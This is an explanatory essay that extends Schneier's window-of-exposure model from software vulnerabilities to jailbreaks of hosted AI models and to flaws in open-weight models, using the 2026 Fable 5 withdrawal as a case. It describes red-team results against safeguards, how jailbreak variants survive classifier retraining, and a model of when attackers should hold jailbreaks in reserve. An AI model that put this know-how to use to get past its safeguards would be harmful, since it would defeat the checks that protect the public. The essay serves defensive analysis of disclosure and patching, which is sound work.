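# Schneier's window of exposure and the disclosure and patching of AI model flaws

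## Schneier's model: how the danger from a flaw rises and falls

The window of exposure measures how much danger a security flaw creates over its lifetime. The cryptographer Bruce Schneier proposed it in *Crypto-Gram* (2000), his monthly newsletter on computer security. He drew the danger as a curve that rises as people discover a flaw, announce it and build tools to attack it, then falls as users install the repair. The window of exposure is the area under that curve. Schneier had ordinary software in mind, but people who find flaws in AI models, such as prompts that get past the safeguards against harmful answers, face a similar choice about whom to tell and how long to wait for a repair.

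A vulnerability is a weakness in a product that lets someone break its security, usually a programming mistake that testing missed. An exploit is a working method or tool that uses the vulnerability. A patch is a change from the maker that removes the vulnerability or blocks its use.

### Secrecy against full disclosure

In the early years of computer networks, people who found a vulnerability told the vendor quietly and waited. CERT, a clearing house founded in 1988, made this a formal procedure. It checked each report, alerted the vendor, and published the details only once a fix existed. But vendors then had no reason to hurry, as Schneier recounted in *Bug secrecy vs. full disclosure* (2001). Some threatened researchers who spoke up, and many vulnerabilities went unpatched for years. Frustrated researchers turned to full disclosure, which means publishing the details to everyone whether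 or not a patch exists. They posted their findings to mailing lists such as Bugtraq, the computer press reported them, and vendors rushed to respond.

By 2000 there was a backlash against full disclosure. Marcus Ranum set off the argument with a talk at the Black Hat security conference, defenders of full disclosure published rebuttals, and a New York judge ruled in a case about DeCSS, a program for unlocking copy-protected DVDs, that distributing an attack tool was illegal. A year later Scott Culp, who managed Microsoft's security response centre, named five damaging pieces of malicious code, including Code Red and Nimda, that attackers had written after researchers demonstrated the underlying vulnerabilities. Defenders replied that the researcher who publishes a vulnerability is often not the first to know about it. Attackers sometimes pass one around for months or years before the vendor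 hears of it, and withholding publication doesn't stop them.

Schneier thought both camps wanted the same thing, a smaller window, and disagreed only about how to get it.

### The five phases

In Phase 1, the vulnerability exists in the product but nobody has found it. Nobody can exploit it, so the curve stays flat, possibly for years.

Phase 2 begins when someone finds the flaw. A few people can now exploit it, and nobody else knows to defend against it. Schneier put the risk anywhere from none to enormous, depending on who those few people are. News of the flaw may spread quickly, slowly or not at all, and someone else may discover it independently.

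Phase 3 begins when the original finder, or someone who found the same vulnerability later, announces it. More people learn of it and the danger rises, although each of them still needs some skill to turn a description into a break-in. Phase 4 begins when someone publishes a tool that automates the attack. In his 2001 restatement, Schneier called this an inflection point with no counterpart in the physical world. People can run the tool without understanding the vulnerability, and copying it costs nothing, so the danger jumps by orders of magnitude.

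Phase 5 starts when the vendor issues a patch. The danger falls only as fast as people install the patch, and some never do. Schneier did not blame system administrators for this, since they faced too many patches, many of them sloppily written and poorly tested. The remaining danger therefore falls slowly, as people replace old systems, and never quite reaches zero.

The phases can be long or short, and a real case may skip some. For example, a vendor may patch a flaw quickly, before anyone announces it or builds a tool to exploit it. Phase 5 may never come, because the vendor does not care or no fix is possible.

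Schneier gave the vertical axis, danger, no unit. The window is the integral of danger over time, ∫ D(t) dt, so its numerical value depends on whether danger is measured by the number of people able to attack, attacks launched, or machines broken into.

### Two ways to shrink the area, and why neither holds

One can lower the curve or shorten it. Lowering it means limiting what attackers can learn about a vulnerability and making tools harder to get, so that there are fewer attackers on any given day. The extreme version of this approach is to outlaw attack tools, which Schneier thought might work in theory but would be impossible to enforce. Researchers continuously find vulnerabilities and publish most of them, attackers write their own exploits, and a ban in one country makes little difference on an international network.

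Shortening the curve means releasing and installing the patch sooner. Advocates of full disclosure publish flaws to embarrass the vendor into acting quickly, hoping that the patch will arrive before the first automatic tool for exploiting them. Schneier objected that many vendors ignored problems even after publication, and many administrators ignored patches. In early 2000, thieves stole credit card numbers using a vulnerability in Microsoft's web server, though a patch had been available for a year and a half.

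Nobody controls the whole curve. A finder who keeps quiet cannot stop the next finder from talking, and a vendor who releases a patch cannot make anyone install it. Schneier also described dozens or hundreds of vulnerabilities with overlapping windows, ten growing while one shrinks, and concluded that defenders would lose the fight to shrink them whichever policy they chose. He proposed making the window matter less by building systems that withstand vulnerabilities. This chiefly meant alarms that detect an intrusion in progress, whatever weakness the intruder used, and people on hand to respond.

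Schneier was selling that service through Counterpane Internet Security, a network-monitoring company he had founded, as he says openly in the essay. A commercial motive does not make his argument wrong, but he did not offer enough support for his claim that such an alarm can close the window "completely". Later evidence supports the general idea better than it supports the alarm. In *SoK*, a survey of AI and software vulnerabilities, Lbath, Suri and colleagues (2026) graded the evidence for 15 proposed defences. They rated it weak for intrusion detection with large language models, and moderate for splitting software into sealed compartments so that a break-in to one part does not open the rest. In the Chrome browser, reports of one class of bug fell from nine to two in six months after engineers isolated websites from one another.

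### An example in attacker-days

Invented numbers can illustrate the trade-off between secrecy and publication. The measure of danger here is attacker-days, the number of people able to attack multiplied by the number of days until a patch exists.

Suppose five attackers know of a vulnerability and its finder tells only the vendor, who takes 100 days to fix it. The total exposure is 5 × 100 = 500 attacker-days. If the finder publishes instead, 500 people can attack, but the embarrassed vendor produces a patch in 10 days. The total is then 500 × 10 = 5,000 attacker-days, ten times as many despite the faster patch.

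If 50 attackers already knew, the total danger under secrecy would be 50 × 100 = 5,000, the same as under publication. If more than 50 knew, publication would be less dangerous.

| Case | Attackers | Days to patch | Attacker-days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secrecy, few know | 5 | 100 | 500 |
| Secrecy, many know | 50 | 100 | 5,000 |
| Publication | 500 | 10 | 5,000 |
| Publication, slower vendor | 500 | 50 | 25,000 |
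| Publication, very fast vendor | 500 | 1 | 500 |

In general, publication is better when the share of eventual attackers who already know about the flaw exceeds the patch time under publication divided by the patch time under secrecy. If the vendor needs 50 days even under the pressure of publication, more than 250 attackers must already know for publication to be better, but if it needs only one day, the threshold is five. The quarrel of 2000 was therefore partly about how many attackers already know and how much publication speeds the patch, neither of which either side had measured.

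The example is crude because it treats all attackers as equally able, leaves out anyone who learns of the flaw during the 100 days of secrecy, and stops counting the danger when the patch appears, which omits all of Phase 5.

### Attacks before and after disclosure

Someone who finds a flaw cannot see how many attackers already know about it, but researchers can sometimes find out afterwards. Bilge and Dumitras (2012), in *Before We Knew It*, did so with records that the security firm Symantec had collected from 11 million computers. They started from publicly known vulnerabilities, identified malicious files that exploited them, and searched the download history for those files at dates before the disclosure. A match meant that someone had been exploiting the vulnerability during Phase 2.

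They found 18 such vulnerabilities, 11 of which had no earlier record of secret use. The hidden attacks lasted between 19 days and 30 months, with an average of 312 days. Dumitraș notes in *Empirical Study of Zero-Day Attacks* that these durations are lower bounds, because they are measured only from the first attack in the data. For 15 of the 18 vulnerabilities, the hidden attacks reached fewer than 1,000 of the 11 million machines. After disclosure, the number of attacks rose by a factor of 2 to 100,000.

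That roughly matches the shape Schneier drew, with a long period of low danger followed by a sharp rise. It gives both camps some support, because attackers sometimes know about a flaw for most of a year before it is disclosed, and publication attracts many more of them. The size of the rise calls for some caution, since Bilge and Dumitras counted downloads before the disclosure date and antivirus detections after it, which are not quite the same thing. The study also began with vulnerabilities that attackers had used, so it cannot show what share of all secret vulnerabilities attackers know about, and the attacker-days example depends on that share.

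Counting affected machines may also understate the danger in Phase 2. Secret attacks tend to target specific victims, and one breach at a weapons maker can do more harm than a thousand infected home computers. Every victim counts equally in the area under the curve unless one weights them.

### From the patch to the device

Shehada and Qian (2026) measured the tail of the curve in *Aftershock*. They followed security fixes from the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system that anyone can read and copy, to Android phones, which run a modified version of the kernel. For 17 vulnerabilities that they had confirmed an attacker could use against Android, the fixes reached Google's Pixel phones a median of 181 days after they appeared in Linux. The median was 149.5 days when counted from the day the vulnerability entered CVE, the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities.

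These medians rest on only eight pairs of a vulnerability and a phone model. Another nine pairs had no fix by the end of the study, so the true delay is probably longer. Among 201 cases that Shehada and Qian could date, fixes took a median of 21.5 days to reach Google's Android kernel releases, and most of the remaining delay came between those releases and the phone. Regular updates did not help much. The Pixel 10 received three more firmware releases by mid-September without a fix for one vulnerability that had been available since 1 July 2026.

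The case also departs from Schneier's order of events, in which the patch comes last and reduces the danger. The Linux patch is public code that shows any reader where the weakness is months before phone owners can install a fix, so for them it works as a Phase 3 announcement.

### The narrowing window of 2026

Lbath and colleagues examined a decade of public records and found that the phases of the curve had mostly not shortened, although one would expect them all to if AI systems can find vulnerabilities and write exploits quickly. The number of recorded vulnerabilities more than doubled, from 39,638 CVE records in the first ten months of 2025 to 89,749 in the same months of 2026, but the intervals barely changed. For vulnerabilities reported through the Zero Day Initiative, a programme that gives vendors 120 days to make repairs before it publishes, the median time from report to fix stayed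 between 96 and 119 days in every year from 2016 to 2026. Among vulnerabilities that the US cybersecurity agency CISA listed as under attack within 90 days of their public record, the median gap between record and listing was 2 to 5 days in every year since 2022.

By contrast, the security firm Mandiant reports that attackers have sped up. In 2018 and 2019 the first known attack came 63 days after the patch on average. By 2023 that gap had fallen to 5 days, and in 2025 it was minus 7, meaning that attacks now tend to come before the patch. But Lbath and colleagues observe that most of that fall happened before language models were finding vulnerabilities in real software.

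The evidence behind all such figures is weak. Bonhomme and Dulaunoy (2026), in *Exploited Before It Was Fixed?*, gathered 3,758 vulnerabilities with evidence of real attacks and could date a patch for only 15.7% of them. Most of their attack dates were the day a catalogue listed the vulnerability, which may be long after the first attack. A measure based on these dates could miss a real acceleration.

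In June 2026, Schneier on Security's *Vulnerability Disclosure in the Age of AI* (2026) passed on a warning from Melissa Hathaway, a writer on cyber policy, about a "rapidly narrowing window of opportunity". On 27 August, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and more than 100 other companies warned that organisations had only months to prepare, according to Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026). Their letter, OpenAI's *A call for collective action on cyber defense*, described a "limited window to strengthen cyber defenses". Schneier reported the letter on 14 September, in a post under Schneier on Security's *Entries Tagged "vulnerabilities"* (2026), alongside news that Microsoft was about to fix a record of about 972 vulnerabilities in one monthly update. He agreed with Microsoft that the time to install a patch had shrunk to "immediately", because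 AI systems can work out an exploit from the patch.

The 2026 warnings use "window" differently from Schneier, whose window of exposure is an amount of danger that everyone wants to shrink. In the warnings, the window is the time defenders have left before attackers have the same tools, so its narrowing is bad news.

That head start depended on keeping a capability scarce. In April 2026 Anthropic restricted Claude Mythos Preview, a model that finds and exploits vulnerabilities by itself, to about 50 organisations. Schneier on Security's *Mythos Sets the World on Edge* called it sensible to let the largest vendors patch first, but pointed out that makers of hospital equipment, industrial controls and regional banking software had to wait. The restriction applied the old strategy of limiting who knows about a vulnerability to the tool that finds vulnerabilities, and it gave those vendors months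 to patch. Lbath and colleagues report that by August a model anyone could download built complete exploits in 12% of attempts on a browser benchmark, against 14% for Mythos Preview.

The warnings and the flat medians are compatible because the warnings rest on what AI systems have done in demonstrations and on a forecast that attackers will follow, while the medians describe what attackers and vendors had visibly done so far. The CISA series also covers only vulnerabilities published up to mid-July. Lbath and colleagues leave open whether defenders handled the surge in vulnerabilities without slowing down or attackers had yet to use these systems at scale. Even if each window stays as long as before, the total area probably grows if the number of windows more than doubles.

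### Whether finding flaws helps at all

In *Is finding security holes a good idea?* (2004), Eric Rescorla asked whether the effort put into finding vulnerabilities reduces the number of break-ins. The flood of reports makes his question more pressing. He argued that this work could reduce break-ins by finding a vulnerability before an attacker who would also have found it, or by using up the supply of vulnerabilities.

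His argument takes the position of someone who has just found a vulnerability that nobody else knows. Let C_pub be the cost of the attacks that follow disclosure, C_priv the cost of secret attacks if a criminal finds it first, and p the probability that a criminal does find it. Disclosing costs C_pub for certain. Staying silent costs nothing if nobody ever finds it again, and C_priv + C_pub if a criminal does, since the secret attacks eventually come to light and the public ones follow. Disclosure therefore pays only if

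p × (C_priv + C_pub) > C_pub.

If secret attacks do a tenth as much harm as public ones, p has to exceed about 91%.

To estimate p, Rescorla examined 1,391 vulnerabilities from a public database. If finding vulnerabilities substantially reduced the number left, discoveries in a piece of software should slow as it ages. He saw no clear slowing in Windows NT 4.0, Solaris, FreeBSD or Red Hat Linux, and when he grouped vulnerabilities by the year in which programmers introduced them, only the 1999 group showed a decline he found credible. If the supply is practically endless, as these results suggest, two people will seldom find the same vulnerability, so p is close to zero and disclosure mostly gives attackers vulnerabilities they would not otherwise have known about. Even if the supply does slowly run out, he argued, harm later is better than harm now, so disclosure is worthwhile only if discovery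 by criminals does at least 12% more harm than discovery by researchers.

Rescorla acknowledged several limits to his argument. The database he used was in bad shape. The argument covers only routine discoveries of familiar kinds of vulnerability, and research into new classes may well be worth the trouble. If criminals are already using a vulnerability, disclosure brings an immediate benefit, which changes the calculation. He also left out the effect that advocates of full disclosure cared about most, pressure on vendors to write better software, because nobody had good data on it. This is a big omission, since Schneier credited that pressure with getting an industry that had belittled vulnerabilities to fix them quickly, though he also lacked good data and relied on history and anecdote.

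Schneier and Rescorla held similar views on the supply of flaws. In Schneier's model, windows of exposure overlap, so closing one leaves the others open. Rescorla's data suggest that new flaws keep appearing at the same rate as before. Both concluded that more effort should go into response.

The value of p may have changed since. Lbath and colleagues cite an estimate that outsiders rediscover only about 5.7% of privately held vulnerabilities in a year, far too few to satisfy Rescorla's inequality quickly. But that estimate is based on flaws found by humans. In October 2026, three parties reported the same flaw in PHP, the language behind much of the web, within six weeks, and attempts to exploit it began before the agreed period of silence had ended. When many people use similar AI systems to search the same code, such duplicate discoveries should become common, and each one strengthens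 the case for disclosure by Rescorla's own reasoning.

Schneier now expects the pool of undiscovered vulnerabilities to drain eventually. In 2000 he thought vulnerabilities would only become more frequent. In September 2026 he predicted on Schneier on Security that the count would keep rising as AI systems improved, then fall as they ran out of vulnerabilities to find, though he would not guess when. The count had not peaked by the following month, when Microsoft's update fixed more than 1,400 vulnerabilities (Krebs on Security, *Category Archives*, 2026). Lbath and colleagues also see no sign that the pool is running out. In the code whose age they could establish, finders were reporting severe bugs at least ten years old 6 to 11 times as often as in 2025.

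Finding flaws is useful only where someone can install the repair. Schneier on Security's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Means for the Future of Cybersecurity* (2026) sorts systems by how easily they can be updated. Phones, browsers and large internet services take updates easily, so the defence should win there, "eventually, probably". Cars, refrigerators, electrical transformers and old banking systems are often hard to update, and the article recommends keeping them off the open internet, behind a firewall that does get updates. There may be a few years of constant break-ins before the balance between attack and defence settles.

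## How a flaw in a hosted model is repaired

A hosted model runs on its provider's servers and users reach it over the internet, so it is among the easiest systems to update. The flaw is usually a jailbreak, a way of prompting the model that gets past the safeguards meant to stop harmful answers. Applying Schneier's five phases to jailbreaks goes beyond what he proposed.

### The phases of a jailbreak

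In Phase 1, the provider has released a model and nobody has found a way past its safeguards. Providers expect this phase to end. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, wrote in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that it is probably impossible to make any model immune to jailbreaks.

Phase 2 begins when someone finds a jailbreak, and Phase 3 begins when that person or a later finder announces it. With software flaws, Phase 4 begins later, when someone has built a tool to exploit the flaw. But many jailbreaks are text that anyone can copy, so publishing one also gives people the tool. Other jailbreaks need purpose-built software and days of skilled work, so Phase 4 still comes later for them.

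Phase 5 changes the most. The provider installs the fix on its own servers, and it applies to everyone from the next request. No users are left on the unpatched version, and an attacker can't keep using it either.

However, the fix is usually less complete than a software patch, which can remove the faulty code. A jailbreak exploits the way a model responds to unusual prompts in general, so there is no single faulty line to remove. Retraining the whole model is expensive, so providers often train a safety classifier to recognise the new technique. This is a smaller AI system that checks the model's inputs or outputs and blocks those it flags as harmful. The weakness in the model remains, and a variant of the technique may still work.

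Quanta Magazine's *Cryptographers Show That AI Protections Will Always Have Holes* describes a mathematical argument by Shafi Goldwasser and her colleagues that any filter using less computing power than the model it guards will have gaps. The argument doesn't establish how long an attacker needs to find one. The danger from a jailbreak falls almost immediately when the provider deploys a fix, but it may rise again when someone finds a variant.

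### Repair from one example

In *Rapid Response* (2024), Peng, Michael and colleagues proposed that providers get good at repairing flaws quickly instead of waiting for a perfect defence. The provider first has to notice a successful attack, through monitoring, a researcher's report or a post online. A language model then writes many attacks in the same style that ask for different harmful things. The provider retrains the safety classifier on these, mixed with ordinary harmless requests. Before deploying the new classifier, the provider checks how many harmless requests it blocks, since a classifier that blocked everything would stop every attack but be useless.

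Peng and colleagues tested the idea with six attack strategies against three models, GPT-4o and two smaller ones. They gave the defence one successful example of each strategy, and a language model generated up to 1,000 more from it. Of the five repair methods they compared, retraining the classifier worked best. It cut the success rate by 99.6% for new attacks that used the same strategies and by 93.6% for those that used variants the defence had not been given. Refusals of ordinary requests barely rose.

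Much of the improvement came from the generated examples. Without them, the retrained classifier let through an average of 12% of attacks across both kinds of test, compared with about 1.3% with them. Filtering by patterns in the text also worked well against the original strategies, but its performance dropped much more on the variants, presumably because it detected an attack's wording rather than the idea behind it.

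The 6.4 in 100 variants that still work after the repair remain a risk because attackers can try again. If each variant succeeded or failed independently, someone with 11 variants that used to work would have a better-than-even chance that at least one still did (1 − 0.936¹¹ ≈ 0.52). With the original strategy, they would need about 173 variants for a better-than-even chance. Real attempts are not independent, and a provider may well ban the account first. But attackers can also study the repair method and design around it, a possibility that Peng and colleagues raised and left for later research.

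They also pointed out that quick repair suits cases where each failure does little harm. If a single answer can cause a disaster, a fix the next day comes too late.

### The interval between patches

*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) accounts for the speed of repair in its estimate of risk. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the risk from a system stays below a stated level. The paper's hypothetical developer updates its model and classifiers every 24 hours, training them on jailbreaks that its classifiers caught, that people posted online or that researchers submitted for a reward. The developer also buys jailbreaks on the black market if a novice could afford them.

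The interval between patches limits how many harmful answers an attacker can use. In the example, a novice gains nothing from more than three harmful answers a day, since the rest of the project takes up their time. A jailbreak therefore gives them at most three useful answers if the developer patches it within 24 hours, and at most 21 if patches are weekly. These limits hold only if the developer notices the jailbreak and the patch works.

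Clymer and colleagues calculate the yearly risk as

R = a × D × ∫ p(t) f(t) dt,

where a is the number of attempts per year, D the damage from a successful one, f(t) the distribution of the time attackers are willing to invest, and p(t) the chance of success after time t. Safeguards reduce the risk by costing attackers time. Suppose a project needs r answers and an attacker can use Q of them a day. With an unguarded model it takes r/Q days. With safeguards it takes r/Q + E(r), where E(r) is the time spent getting past them. A universal jailbreak, one that works across a wide range of harmful requests, pushes E(r) towards zero for everybody who has it, and a successful patch pushes it back up. The window of exposure, in these terms, is the time during which E(r) is low, weighted by how many people can take advantage.

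Clymer and colleagues also simulated the sudden and complete failure of all safeguards. The risk took three months to cross the threshold because attackers still needed a long time to finish their projects, so a developer that fixed the problem or restricted access within one month would be in time. The inputs were only illustrative, and Clymer and colleagues call the one-month limit arbitrary. They do not say what to do about harms that take only a few days, which is a serious gap for cyberattacks, where one working exploit may be enough.

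### How long safeguards held in 2026

The usual measure of a safeguard's strength is how long experts need to break it. Xander Davies of the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, reported in *State of Jailbreaks* (2025) that this time rose from 10 minutes to 7 hours within six months for some models. The institute had still broken every system it tried.

Anthropic's defences held up much better in January 2026. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), an analysis by the Washington think tank CNAS, reports that the company's testers made more than 198,000 attempts over more than 1,700 hours without finding a universal jailbreak, though they did find narrower ones. A month later the UK AI Security Institute announced an automated technique that produced universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems.

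In April the institute took six hours to develop a universal jailbreak for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. OpenAI updated the safeguards several times, but a configuration problem prevented the institute from checking the final version, The Decoder reported. The institute also found universal jailbreaks for GPT-5.6 in every round of testing before launch, some within hours. OpenAI blocked the specific attacks, but the institute expected further testing to find similar ones, according to Penligent's summary of OpenAI's documentation.

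Providers have made the repair more systematic. For GPT-5.6, OpenAI promised to reproduce each reported jailbreak, block it and test again, and it used over 700,000 GPU-hours to search automatically for universal jailbreaks. For GPT-6 Astra, released later in the year, OpenAI kept the old jailbreaks as tests so that a repaired flaw would not return unnoticed. OpenAI reported that Astra refused 91.5% of the requests in its cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic found no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak for its later Fable 5.1.

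These results aren't directly comparable, because the testers had different access, tasks and amounts of time. They do suggest that safeguards have become harder to break, but that a skilled team can still often make progress against them in a few days.

### Jailbreaks held in reserve

Tests and monitoring reveal only the attacks that somebody chooses to use. The essay *Attackers are not burning their best jailbreaks (yet)* argues that an attacker may do better to wait, because using a jailbreak makes it easier for the provider to discover, and the same technique may allow more damage with a later model.

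The essay includes a simple model of this choice. Let h be the jailbreak's half-life, the number of months after which it has a 50% chance of still working, and let τ be the number of months in which AI capabilities double. If the attacker waits Δ months, and each doubling adds one unit of value, the expected value is

U(Δ) = (1 + Δ/τ) × 2^(−Δ/h).

Setting the derivative to zero gives the best delay, Δ* = h/ln 2 − τ, where h is the jailbreak's half-life, or no delay if that number is negative. The essay takes τ to be 4.3 months, so waiting is better when the half-life is longer than about three months. A jailbreak with a half-life of two months is best used at once, while one with a half-life of a year is best held for about 13 months.

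An attacker who holds back a jailbreak lengthens Phase 2, the time before anyone announces the flaw. The window grows little meanwhile, because the attacker isn't using the jailbreak. But the provider has no attack to learn from, and the danger rises higher once the attacker uses it on a more capable model. Frequent changes to the safeguards shorten a jailbreak's half-life, which pushes attackers to act earlier, against weaker models.

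All this is speculative. The essay's author thinks it reasonably likely that well-funded groups are stockpiling jailbreaks but presents no direct evidence. The assumed growth in value of one unit per doubling could be too high or too low.

### Detection and response

Monitoring how people use a hosted model is the equivalent of Schneier's alarm. Anthropic keeps customer data for its Fable 5 model for 30 days so that it can investigate jailbreaks. It admits in *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* that this policy has lost it goodwill with customers.

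When a researcher publicly claimed to have jailbroken Fable 5, Anthropic examined the examples and concluded that some had not come from the model and that the rest contained only public information. It then reviewed recent usage and found no evidence that anyone had bypassed the safeguards to obtain dangerous content, SecurityWeek reported. Makers of ordinary software seldom have such a record of how attackers used their product.

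The record covers only 30 days, though. The hidden software attacks that Bilge and Dumitras studied lasted most of a year on average, and the record would not show when an attack that long began. Reviewers also have to recognise a harmful answer, which the classifier failed to do, although they have more time.

### Claude Fable 5, June 2026

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public on 9 June 2026. It shares its underlying model with Claude Mythos 5, which went only to a few trusted organisations, so only the safeguards kept the public from the full cyber capabilities. In a test on the Firefox browser, Mythos 5 built a complete exploit in 88.4% of trials, compared with 8.8% for Claude Opus 4.8, the older public model, according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026).

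Fable 5's safeguards work in two stages. A detector that reads the model's internal activity screens all traffic and passes anything suspicious to a classifier, which helps decide whether to block it. On most services, Opus 4.8 answers blocked requests instead. Anthropic trained the classifier on harmful exchanges, copies of those exchanges altered to imitate likely jailbreaks, and automatically generated attacks, much as Peng and colleagues had suggested.

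Anthropic expected these defences to hold for several days against continuous attack by top experts. A public contest on a similar set of safeguards drew about 100,000 attempts and produced two narrow jailbreaks and no universal one. But the UK AI Security Institute had a jailbreak for single questions within a few hours, and after about two more days it could sometimes get the model through several steps of a longer attack, though not reliably through a whole one. Another tester, Trajectory Labs, already had a jailbreak for an earlier version of the safeguards and needed five days to adapt it to the launch version.

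Within days of the release, a report by Amazon researchers reached the US government. The researchers had found a way to get Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code demonstrating an exploit. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, phoned the Treasury secretary about the report, and the National Security Agency told the White House that the model's guardrails could be removed, according to *Anthropic Is Still at Odds With the White House Over Claude* (2026).

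Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reports conflicting accounts of 12 June. Officials said they had spent hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at Anthropic said the company received a call at 1 p.m. that gave it 90 minutes and no details of the threat. According to Fortune (2026), the White House adviser David Sacks said the administration had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the model, and that Amodei had refused. At 5:21 p.m. Anthropic received an export control directive barring all foreign nationals from Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it withdrew both models for everyone.

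The two sides also disagreed about how serious the jailbreak was. Officials maintained that it unlocked dangerous cyber capabilities, according to Fortune (2026). Anthropic called it narrow and said it had exposed nothing unique to its strongest models. In Anthropic's tests, Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7 all found the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tried, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the one exploit. Katie Moussouris, who runs the security firm Luta Security, read the report unpaid at Anthropic's request. She told The Atlantic that she saw only "the model working as intended" for defence (quoted in Willison, 2026).

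The public evidence supports Anthropic's position on what the report contained. It is less conclusive about what the technique might have led to, because Anthropic compared models on the results in the report and officials released no tests of their own. The UK institute went from single questions to longer attacks in about two days, which gives some reason to worry about a jailbreak that looks narrow at first.

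Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocked the reported technique in more than 99% of cases. This is in line with the results of Peng and colleagues, whose defence let through 0.4% of attempts using strategies it had seen. Anthropic gave no figure for variants of the technique, but Peng and colleagues' defence let through 16 times as many attempts when they used variants of the strategies it had seen.

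The new classifier also flagged more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. Anthropic had already set Fable 5's classifiers to block many requests that were probably harmless, as a safety margin. It still blocks much of the work it considers low-risk, such as finding vulnerabilities that other tools can find. Anthropic did not say how many more harmless requests the new classifier stops. On a service handling ten million coding requests a day (an invented figure), blocking one more in every thousand would interrupt 10,000 a day.

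The government let some US organisations back onto Mythos 5 on 26 June and lifted the controls on 30 June. Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July, after what Bove called a fragile truce (*Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, 2026).

### What the withdrawal did to the window

Withdrawing a hosted model ends exposure to its flaws, even if no fix exists yet. By contrast, when a software vendor stops selling a faulty program, the copies already installed keep running. Anthropic withdrew Fable 5 three days after its public release, and for the next 19 days nobody outside the company could use the jailbreak.

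How much danger withdrawing Fable 5 removed depends on what attackers could do without it. Suppose 1,000 attackers wanted the results in the Amazon report. If none of them could get those results elsewhere, the 19-day withdrawal prevented 19,000 attacker-days of use. If 950 of them could get the same results from another model, it prevented only 50 × 19 = 950. If all of them could, as Anthropic's tests suggest, it prevented almost nothing on those tasks. But if the jailbreak gave access to anything close to the full abilities of Mythos 5, as the government believed, other public models were a poor substitute and the withdrawal removed most of the danger.

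If other models could find the vulnerabilities in the report, defenders, too, could find them without Fable 5, so they lost little on that work. But they and everyone else lost the model for everything else it did better, including tasks unrelated to security.

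## Why released weights cannot be patched

Schneier allowed for cases in which Phase 5, the patch, never comes because the vendor does not care or no fix is possible. The same issue of his newsletter mentioned a flaw in Windows 95, 98, NT and 2000 that Microsoft did not plan to patch. He did not consider a case that arises with open-weight models, whose weights (the numbers that make a model work) anyone can download and run. The developer may care and have a fix ready, but some people with flawed copies prefer to keep the flaw.

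### After the download

*Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) describes open weights as having "no undo button". A developer that finds a flaw in its released model can publish corrected weights, warn users about the old ones and ask hosting sites such as Hugging Face to take them down. But it can't change or recall copies that people have already downloaded, or see what they do with them.

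Taking down the original also leaves modified copies in circulation. Many users fine-tune a model (train it further to add, change or remove behaviour) and upload the result under a new name. Hugging Face hosted more than two million public models by 2025, according to *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026). Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) observe in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* that a developer's terms of use do not reliably carry over when someone uploads a modified version.

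*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien et al., 2026) compares two OpenAI releases from 2025. In April, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a hosted model. Outside evaluators found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, so OpenAI restored the previous version. Later that year it released gpt-oss-120b with open weights, and people were soon downloading it from Hugging Face more than 3 million times a month. If gpt-oss-120b had turned out to have the same fault, OpenAI could have stopped offering it, but every existing copy would have kept the fault.

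### When the person running the model wants the fix

Suppose a company uses an open-weight model to answer customers, and strangers find a way to make it reveal customers' records. The company is the victim, so it wants the corrected weights. This is much like ordinary software, where a patch exists but getting people to install it is difficult. Tse and colleagues point out that an update to an open-weight model works only if the businesses that built on the model choose to adopt it.

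Users may adopt new weights more slowly than they adopt software patches. A company that has fine-tuned the old weights has to repeat its own training and tests before it can switch. A company may also not know it is using the model if a supplier renamed it and built it into another product.

DoorDash, the American food delivery company, estimated that replacing one Chinese model embedded in a larger system could take six months, according to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026). DoorDash and Airbnb both said they had no commercial agreement with any Chinese developer and had paid none of them. A developer with an urgent fix would therefore have no customer list for sending a warning.

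After an investigation, the Republican chairmen of two House committees warned in November 2026 that if Chinese open-weight models become established in American business, removing them would take several years and cost taxpayers billions, as Smalley (2026) reported for The Record in *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen*. They compared the task to removing Huawei and ZTE network equipment, for which Congress funded a $5 billion programme. In their report, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party say that replacing a model can take months of work. Several years is plausible for a whole economy in which many firms don't know which models they are running, but the estimate is based more on the comparison with Huawei than on any measurement of AI models. The warning is also about removing the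 models altogether, which is a bigger job than installing a corrected version.

The chairmen's recommendations include an AI bill of materials, which lists the models inside a product. This would also help with ordinary flaws, because a company has to know which models it has before it can update them.

### When the person running the model is the attacker

Suppose the flaw is a weak safeguard, and the model will help with a cyberattack if someone asks in the right way. The provider of a hosted model can fix it for all users, including attackers. But an attacker who has the weights can keep using the old version indefinitely, and has no reason to install one that refuses.

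Schneier drew no curve for either situation, so the two below are an extension of his model with invented numbers. Let D₀ be the danger on the day the developer publishes corrected weights. If the users want the fix and half of those still exposed install it every h months, the danger after t months is

D(t) = D₀ × 2^(−t/h),

and the area under the curve, however long one waits, never exceeds D₀ × h/ln 2. If the holders are attackers, D(t) stays at D₀, and the area after T months is D₀ × T, which has no limit.

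The table starts with 1,000 companies in one case and 1,000 attackers in the other, and sets h at six months.

| Months after the fix | Companies still exposed | Company-months so far | Attackers with the old version | Attacker-months so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 0 | 1,000 | 0 |
| 6 | 500 | 4,300 | 1,000 | 6,000 |
| 12 | 250 | 6,500 | 1,000 | 12,000 |
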